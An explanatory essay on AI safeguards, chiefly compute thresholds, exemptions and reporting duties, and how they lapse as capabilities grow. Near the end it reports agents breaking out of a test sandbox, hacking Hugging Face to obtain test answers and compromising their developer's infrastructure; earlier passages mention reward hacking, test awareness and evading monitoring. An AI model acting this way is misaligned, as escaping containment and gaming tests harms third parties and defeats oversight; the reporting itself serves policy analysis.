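# AI safeguards set for weaker systems, and what makes anyone revisit them

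## How a safeguard comes to depend on what AI could do when it was written

An AI safeguard is a rule, test or technical check meant to keep an artificial intelligence system from causing serious harm. Governments write some into law, such as a duty to report very large models. Companies write others into their own safety policies, and researchers supply the tests and monitoring methods that both depend on. The best-known safeguards date from 2023 to 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems improve significantly from one month to the next, while a major law usually takes years to draft and negotiate.

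Every safeguard combines a rule with a belief about what AI systems can do, and the belief is the part that becomes outdated. This belief is the safeguard's capability assumption, which drafters often leave unstated. A law that requires developers to report only very large models is based on the assumption that smaller ones can't do much damage. A company that tests a model once, before release, and relies on the result for a year assumes that nothing its customers add afterwards will give the model a dangerous new skill.

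*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that much AI governance relies on a version of the assumption in which a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. This was reasonable because researchers had found "scaling laws", regular mathematical relationships between computing power and performance, and only a few companies could afford the largest training runs. The assumption has become less safe since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer.

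### The kinds of safeguard

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold attaches duties to models above a set amount: 10^26 operations in a 2023 US executive order, and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that compute is an appealing measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check the figure. Nobody can measure a dangerous ability until the model exists. But compute is only a proxy for danger. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024 were split over what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that compute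 alone should not decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

The US *Executive Order 14110* (2023, Federal Register) describes models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. For reporting purposes, it set a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This assumes that the amount of computation used in training indicates which models could have those dangerous capabilities. The drafters seem to have known the assumption was shaky, because the thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, which the Secretary would then update regularly.

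"Frontier model" also has two meanings. In ordinary usage, it means a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Lawmakers want a definition that is easier to check. *California SB 53* (2025), which the online archive AGORA reproduces, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The two definitions cover the same models only while the most capable models are also the ones that took the most computing to train.

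An exemption leaves a class of models, developers or uses outside a rule. Any threshold creates one for whatever falls below it. SB 53 adds another based on revenue, so only frontier developers that take in more than $500 million a year, including affiliates, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but they wrote in the same act that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation might then be needed. The assumption about capability is therefore explicit in the text.

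A safe harbor is a provision that treats anyone who follows a specified practice as compliant, or protects them from liability. California's SB 53 includes one for reporting safety incidents. State officials may designate a federal reporting standard, and a developer that declares its intent to follow that standard, and does so, counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. A safe harbor can become inadequate as AI changes, because a practice that suited one generation of models may not suit the next.

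Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, within an agreed scope that reflects what the testers thought the system could do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for one ability that would raise the risk of severe harm. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices simulate key steps in a biological weapons attack, with and without access to a model, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Developers use such results in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model proves dangerous. In it, the developer names in advance the abilities that would be intolerable without adequate protection.

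Research claims about interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring also work as safeguards. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behavior. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to catch unsafe intentions or errors. Researchers test these methods on particular models, so anyone who relies on a positive result for a newer model assumes that it is similar to the tested ones in the ways that matter.

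### Three ways the assumption lapses

Sometimes the quantity in a rule, such as training compute, stops tracking capability. Developers can now get better answers by using more computing power when a model runs, without more training. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small model with openly available weights, which matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini once researchers had it generate and combine many attempts at an answer. A regulator who looked only at training compute would have missed this improvement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives another example, distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one and gets comparable ability with much less compute.

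A test can also reach its ceiling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by "time horizon", the length of task (timed on human experts) that a model is predicted to complete half the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A score near the top of such a test still shows that a model is at least that good, but it gives little indication of how much better the model might be, which is what someone applying a safety threshold needs to know.

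People also use AI in ways that the rule's writers did not foresee. In the fall of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Goemans and colleagues treat the case as a sign of what bad actors can do with a capable model and some engineering. Building such a system costs little compared with training a model, and the method spreads freely once somebody knows it. A developer can test many such combinations before release, but not all of them. It cannot test some at all, because it lacks the classified data or military hardware they require. These missing ingredients may matter a lot. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

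A safeguard can remain adequate after the assumption behind it lapses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that adequacy depends on the existing margin of protection, the new demands on it and how people respond. A generous margin can absorb a good deal of progress, so even clear evidence that AI capability was growing faster than the means of controlling it would not settle whether a given protection was still enough. But once the assumption lapses, the original reason for confidence is gone, and somebody has to supply a new one.

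### Left alone, kept or loosened

A rule that nobody has looked at since it was written may have exactly the same wording as one that somebody re-examined and decided to keep, so outsiders can easily confuse the two. The effects of both may have changed a great deal, which political scientists call policy drift. But a decision to keep a rule leaves reasons that other people can check, so outsiders should look for a record of them, such as a review, a published finding or a stated justification.

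California probably kept its compute threshold deliberately, whether or not that was a good choice. Bommasani and colleagues, whose working group Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, advised in June 2025 against using training compute thresholds alone, for reasons that included rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency and the shift of computing from training to use. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 was an attempt to implement the group's recommendations. The legislators knew of the criticism and still used 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, though they put the heaviest duties only on high-revenue developers and told the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year.

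President Trump revoked the federal order on January 20, 2025, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the notes to the US Code. A second order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review immediately every policy, regulation and other action taken under the revoked order. This sweeping review was prompted by a new administration's priorities, not by any measurement of what AI could do. In 2026 a further order, number 14409, set up a voluntary framework for companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow.

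Loosening a safeguard can improve it, because safeguards can become too strict as they age. If training budgets keep growing, a threshold that once covered only a few extraordinary models will eventually cover ordinary ones, and their developers will take on duties meant for others. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), tells clients that a developer outside the act's scope today may not stay outside it, since there is no guarantee that the thresholds will keep pace with training techniques. If that happens, raising the threshold would be the right fix. The same threshold can also be too strict and too lax at once, covering a large but unremarkable model while missing a small one that reasons for a long time or learned from a better model's outputs.

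### The main safeguards beside the models of their day

The table below uses two measures, METR's time horizon and an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into a single score for general capability.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | Leading model at the time (Epoch AI score) | Time horizon then | December 2026 (about 40 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company safety frameworks, 2023 | Testers can detect the dangerous abilities a developer names in advance | GPT-4 (126) | About 5 minutes | About 500 times as long |
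| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Models that the government needs to hear about take more than 10^26 operations to train | GPT-4 (126) | About 5 minutes | About 500 times as long |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Training above 10^25 operations is a fair default sign of systemic risk | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | About 20 minutes | About 100 times as long |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for the heaviest duties, picks out the developers to watch | GPT-5 (150) | 2 hours 17 minutes | Nearly 20 times as long |

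The figure for GPT-5 is METR's own, but those for 2023 and 2024 are rough estimates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes in early 2025 and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. The estimates extend that trend backwards.

Leading models can now finish software and research tasks that take a human expert about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports this of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for task length. These figures are consistent with GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, which would grow to roughly 40 hours after 15 months at that rate. METR had to add much longer tasks to see this, so the comparison with earlier years is approximate. The full title of the METR update behind these reports,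 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR has separately estimated that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Progress is uneven, and some older assumptions still hold. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A safeguard that relies on people having better judgment in that sort of work has a sounder basis than one that relies on models being unable to write long programs.

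People drafting safeguards in 2023 and 2024 could only partly have foreseen the progress that followed. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and by about 14 a year afterwards. Extending the earlier trend to December 2026 gives a score of about 147, which OpenAI's o3 reached in April 2025. The highest score in Epoch's data, which run to August 2026, is 162, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

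## Training-compute thresholds and falling compute needs

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, when no model on the market had taken that much computing to train. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model to pass it was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, so the threshold never covered a released model while it was in force, although companies also had to tell the government about large training runs they were planning.

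Setting a threshold that no existing model met made some sense at the time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of compute thresholds, describes them as a way to deal with "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models lack today but may soon develop. GPT-4 couldn't design a biological weapon, so a regulator could leave models of its size alone, test whatever came next, and raise the threshold if the tests found nothing. This reasoning supports a threshold somewhere above GPT-4 but not 10^26 in particular, and Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for that figure.

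The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under the AI Act, adopted in June 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold covered the best-known model of the day and probably a few rivals of similar size. Developers of models above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

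California, New York and Illinois all adopted the American figure, and a draft federal bill uses it too. The legal definition of a frontier model now rests on a number that was chosen to exclude every model that existed at the time.

### How fast a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, through better data, model designs and training methods. Suppose that an ability takes C operations to train today and that efficiency improves g-fold each year. After one year the same ability takes C/g operations, after two years C/g^2, and after t years:

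C / g^t

If an ability needed 10^26 operations at the start, then after three years at g = 3 it needs 27 times fewer, or about 3.7 × 10^24. At g = 6, it needs 216 times fewer, or about 4.6 × 10^23. A developer that still spends 10^26 operations after three years gets a model that would have taken 27 or 216 times as many at the start. That larger number of operations is the model's effective compute.

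Estimates of g vary widely. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, found that better algorithms add the equivalent of a doubled training budget every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability and puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Analyses of the falling cost of matching an older model's benchmark scores give figures of 16- to 26-fold. These probably overstate the gain in training efficiency, since newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on the test questions.

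| Yearly gain (g) | Operations needed after three years, starting from 10^26 | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |

Because g compounds, moving it from 2.5 to 6 changes the three-year answer about 14-fold, which is more than the gap between the European and American thresholds. A legislator who wanted to adjust a threshold by formula would have to pick a value of g, and that choice would matter more than almost anything else in the rule.

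Treating g as a single constant is also a simplification. Davidson explains that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026). In an example with invented numbers, a new design saves only about 10% of the compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A small developer might therefore gain much less from published advances than the formula predicts.

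The rate may also have risen recently. One sign is a faster fall in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen after the first and usually largest stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about 0.156 a year after that. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so these figures don't give g directly. But an estimate of g based on models from before 2026 could well be too low for the years that follow.

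### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until recently, the claim that frontier developers might need less training compute than the 10^26 threshold was mostly a forecast. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added on X that many had taken considerably fewer and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figures.

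Kaplan also made a stronger prediction, reported in the fullest account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. As AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But the amount of computing used to train any one model has become a poor guide to what that model can do.

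Anthropic's disclosure gave no totals for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well be above the threshold. Nesov's working figure for Fable 5, 3 × 10^26, is a guess. If it is right, the most capable model of mid-2026 was also a frontier model in the legal sense, and the models below the threshold were the next tier down.

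It is also unclear exactly what the figure includes. McCandlish reportedly confirmed that it covers training done after the first stage, but it remains open whether Anthropic counted the compute used to produce synthetic data, or any share of a larger model's training when a smaller one learned from it. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned from Mythos in this way. Outside estimates based only on how many chips a company ran, and for how long, can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because chips perform at least twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

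The legal effect on Anthropic may be small, because California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic probably has. However, the act requires a published report for each new frontier model, and a model below that threshold doesn't count as one, however capable it is. If Kaplan's prediction comes true, a company could lead the field and have no duties under the act.

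### Ability that a count of training operations misses

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Developers and users can also make a model more capable in ways that add little or nothing to its training-compute count.

Extra computing at inference, the stage when people use a finished model, can substitute for training, as it did when the small Qwen3-4B matched o3-mini. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the system does more computing at inference. Neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked US order accounted for this. Someone has to pay for the extra computing each time the system tackles a problem, which makes it hard to offer the ability to millions of people but is a much smaller obstacle for a well-funded attacker who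 needs a single good answer.

Distillation creates a different gap. The small "student" model may take very few operations to train, because most of its ability comes from the training of its larger "teacher". Maldonado lists related methods, such as storing a model's internal numbers less precisely (quantization) or deleting the least useful ones (pruning), which produce smaller models that keep much of the original's behaviour. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision in favour of California's wording.

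Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, also adds a lot of ability for little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that improvements made after the first stage of training can match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually uses about 1% of the compute of the original run. A developer can also start from another developer's finished model, reuse parts of it, or expand it into a larger one. Ansari cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos that treats all of these as ways to get around a threshold.

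Legislators have tried to fix the measure by counting compute cumulatively. The EU's rule counts the operations used in every activity meant to improve a model before release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under this method, a model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning totals 1.1 × 10^26 and crosses the American threshold, though its pretraining alone would not. SB 53 also counts later training. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new one once someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

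Heim and Koessler opposed cumulative counting in 2024. They argued that the known scaling laws describe only pretraining, that fine-tuning was too small to change the total much, and that regulators could not keep re-measuring models that many different companies modify. The point about size is much weaker now, because developers use reinforcement learning on a large scale and get much of their progress from it. The practical objection still holds. Even a perfect cumulative count stops at release, so it misses the compute used for inference. It also handles distillation poorly, because the EU's wording seems to cover the compute used to generate the student model's data but not the compute used to train the teacher model.

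### Whether to move the line down or up

Heim and Koessler recommend training compute as a first filter and don't claim that it measures danger. They favor it partly because it rises with cost, which spares companies that can't afford large runs. Models above the threshold get closer scrutiny, such as tests for dangerous abilities, and the results determine which protections they need. *Transformer* makes the same case from small companies' point of view. Without a filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, and most of that effort would go into models nobody seriously expects to be dangerous.

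According to Ansari's summary, the AI researcher Sara Hooker objects that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor consistent in direction, and that much of a model's ability depends on how people use it. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism overlooks the modest role they propose for compute thresholds, which is to serve as an initial filter. That is a good reply when a harmless model crosses the threshold, since its developer only has to complete some paperwork and an evaluation. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the more careful test that was supposed to correct the filter's mistakes. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence of this second problem, and Hooker has the stronger argument at 10^26.

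Lowering the threshold is the obvious response. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026, according to 机器之心. As a rough check, the drift formula implies that an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have needed only 10^25 by early 2025 if g is 6, or by spring 2026 if g is 2.5. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore restore roughly the coverage that the executive order started with, though a little late.

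When a bill drafted by Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November, he argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations of leading models, and that the costs could give richer laboratories an advantage over smaller ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

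The comparison with 10^27 looks weaker after the disclosure a few days later. Some of the largest models may be near that figure, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models are less than ten times above the proposed line, if they are above it at all. Not every developer can afford 10^25 operations, either. By Heim and Koessler's arithmetic, an Nvidia A100, the standard AI training chip a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a thousand of them would take about a year to reach 10^25. But newer chips are much faster, and the price of computing will keep falling. Sacks's word "eventually" is therefore fair, and much depends on how the law defines a large developer.

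Forecasts of how many models will exceed compute thresholds support the worry about keeping those thresholds fixed. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with large numbers of qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time. These forecasts depend on outside estimates of training compute, which Anthropic says have been too high for its own models, so the number of models above 10^26 FLOP may grow more slowly than expected.

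Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, with periodic reviews, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is the American threshold, while Anthropic urges the United States to adopt the European one. Both suggestions are reasonable because a threshold can serve two purposes, which used to coincide but which no single number can serve for long. A threshold for watching the few most advanced models for abilities nobody has seen before should rise as training runs grow. But if the aim is to cover every model with a known dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to train.

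The burden that a compute threshold places on developers probably matters more than the threshold itself. A low threshold is easy to defend if crossing it means sending the government a short notice, but hard to defend if it means annual audits. The EU's rebuttable presumption is a sensible compromise because it starts with a low number but lets developers of unremarkable models rebut the presumption. The Commission can also change the number, and the EU's underlying definition of "high-impact capabilities" refers to the most advanced models rather than to a fixed amount of compute.

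### Revenue, pretraining loss and capability indices

Revenue is the easiest alternative to compute, and SB 53 already uses it to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. A revenue threshold doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve, and it spares companies that couldn't afford to comply. But it measures the company rather than the model, so it would miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale or a small firm with a dangerous distilled model. New York's original bill set a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, which the March 2026 amendments removed. That minimum would have become outdated even faster than a compute threshold, because $100 million buys more operations each year and each operation achieves more.

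Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, so better predictions mean lower loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people are better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

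Loss has some advantages over compute as a safety measure. It reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs, so it would have captured the efficiency gains behind Anthropic's smaller training runs. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). If that scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual, at that loss the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half. OpenAI's best internal model stood at 0.732 in November 2026. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, it would enter that range in about two and a half months.

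Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The figures below, from 机器之心's account, give each model's pretraining loss and its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
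|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 shows a bigger problem with limits based on loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better but is less capable, so a limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

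Pretraining loss would also be easy to manipulate. A developer could make it look worse by changing the last phase of pretraining without weakening the finished product, so customers wouldn't notice. Even accurate figures are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character would fix that problem, but developers would still have to agree on test texts that none of them had trained on.

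Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's audits of four recent models give this some support. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). This is thin evidence, as Kaplan admits. It comes from four models by one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to realise it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

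A capability index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids the problem with reinforcement learning because it measures the finished model. Ho and colleagues' method assigns each model an ability level and each benchmark a difficulty level, so researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. When benchmarks become too easy, harder ones can replace them on the same scale. A developer who wanted a lower score would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests, and auditors are more likely to catch cheating than a small change to pretraining.

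An index has weaknesses too. Scores depend on how much effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models only in their public ones, so small differences between the companies mean little. A general score also doesn't show how good a model is at designing pathogens, the sort of ability most of these laws address. Maldonado proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, define frontier models by the specific capabilities that create the risks and update the definition regularly.

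Anthropic's own proposal would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. All of these require a model that is already at least partly trained. A regulator who wants to know about a model before training starts still has to ask how much compute the developer plans to use, and for that purpose nobody has yet found a good substitute for a compute threshold.

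## Exemptions and reporting rules that assume harm begins at release

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but lawmakers also have to decide when in a model's life the duties start. For many duties, they chose the day the developer releases the model. That was reasonable when AI models did little except answer questions, because a chatbot had few ways to harm outsiders before they could use it. Developers now build agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. An agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as some of OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026.

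### Research and testing before sale

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI that a company places on the market or puts into service. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before that point, and Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and used only for scientific research. The act's explanatory recitals give freedom of science and support for innovation as the reasons. Product safety law often works this way; a carmaker, for example, is free to crash prototypes on its own track, and the authorities inspect the car it wants to sell.

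The exclusion rests on an assumption about capability, that a system being tested will stay inside its test environment. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to collect data. A model that gets out during a test its developer meant to keep inside fits that definition badly.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, gets similar treatment. According to recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model which only writes code for its own researchers qualifies. The Commission can still hear about a model before release, because a developer must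 notify it within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass the 10^25 threshold. The Commission would then know that the model was coming, but not what the developer was already using it for.

### Models that were on the market first

Article 111 of the act gives existing products more time. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are exempt indefinitely if they were on sale before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

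The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Legislators had a fair reason for these terms: a company can't easily go back and document how it built a product under older rules. They also assumed that an old system is no more dangerous than it was on the day of sale. That assumption has held up fairly well for general-purpose models. The exempt models are now more than a year old and far behind the frontier, and the exemption ends automatically in 2027. Users can still make an old model more capable by building better software around it, but they could usually do more with a new one.

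The high-risk exemption has aged worse because of the postponement. Any system that a company sells before the new start date counts as an existing one, so moving the date by 16 months exempts products built on the models of 2027, which nobody had in mind when the act passed in 2024.

### Open models and the shrinking gap

Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act lightens the duties of developers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces). They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. According to the recitals, open models help research and innovation. Outsiders can also learn much of what the documentation would contain from the published material. The exemption doesn't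 apply if the model poses systemic risk.

This arrangement is safe if dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, early enough for regulators to prepare before open models catch up. In The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed models. He concludes that people will need "really superior models" to fend off attacks. OpenAI sells such models, so Lehane has a commercial interest in the claim.

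Even if Lehane is right, a gap measured in months means less than it used to. If the best open model is six months behind, the 3.6-month doubling time given earlier puts it 1.7 doublings behind the 40-hour time horizon, so it would manage tasks of about 12 or 13 hours. That is more than five times the figure for GPT-5, the leading model when California passed SB 53. Regulators who spotted a new danger in closed models would have half a year to act before open models posed it too, less time than most legislatures need to draft a bill.

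Abolishing the exemption would do little about this, however, because the duties it removes are mostly paperwork, and even closed models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to be tested for dangerous abilities. The weakness is in the presumption of systemic risk that ends the exemption, because it depends on training compute. A developer could distill a capable open model from a larger one, stay below 10^25 operations, and keep the lighter duties unless the Commission designated the model on other grounds.

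After release, a company can withdraw a closed model or add a filter to it, but it can't recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in British regulation. Lawmakers were right to treat release as the decisive moment for open models, and the useful checks have to come before it.

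### Revenue floors

In the United States, the main exemption is for companies below a revenue floor, which California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act both set at $500 million a year. SB 53 originally set it at $100 million. According to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis, the changes made to meet opponents' concerns included raising the floor, excluding models below the compute threshold and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030. The changes also removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. That power would have made later corrections easier.

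Legislators set a revenue floor on the assumption that the developers most likely to cause a catastrophe already had large sales. AI companies earn most of their money by giving customers access to their models, so a developer usually reaches the floor only after releasing a model. A laboratory that kept a very capable model for internal use could stay under the floor for years.

Under the text of SB 53 passed by the California Legislature, only frontier developers above the revenue floor must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that uses its models only internally is thus the most likely to escape this duty. Every frontier developer must still report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. OpenAI is far above the floor, so revenue had nothing to do with what happened next.

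### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that the company had not released.

OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The models got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI confirms in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the agents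 to target Hugging Face, and that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

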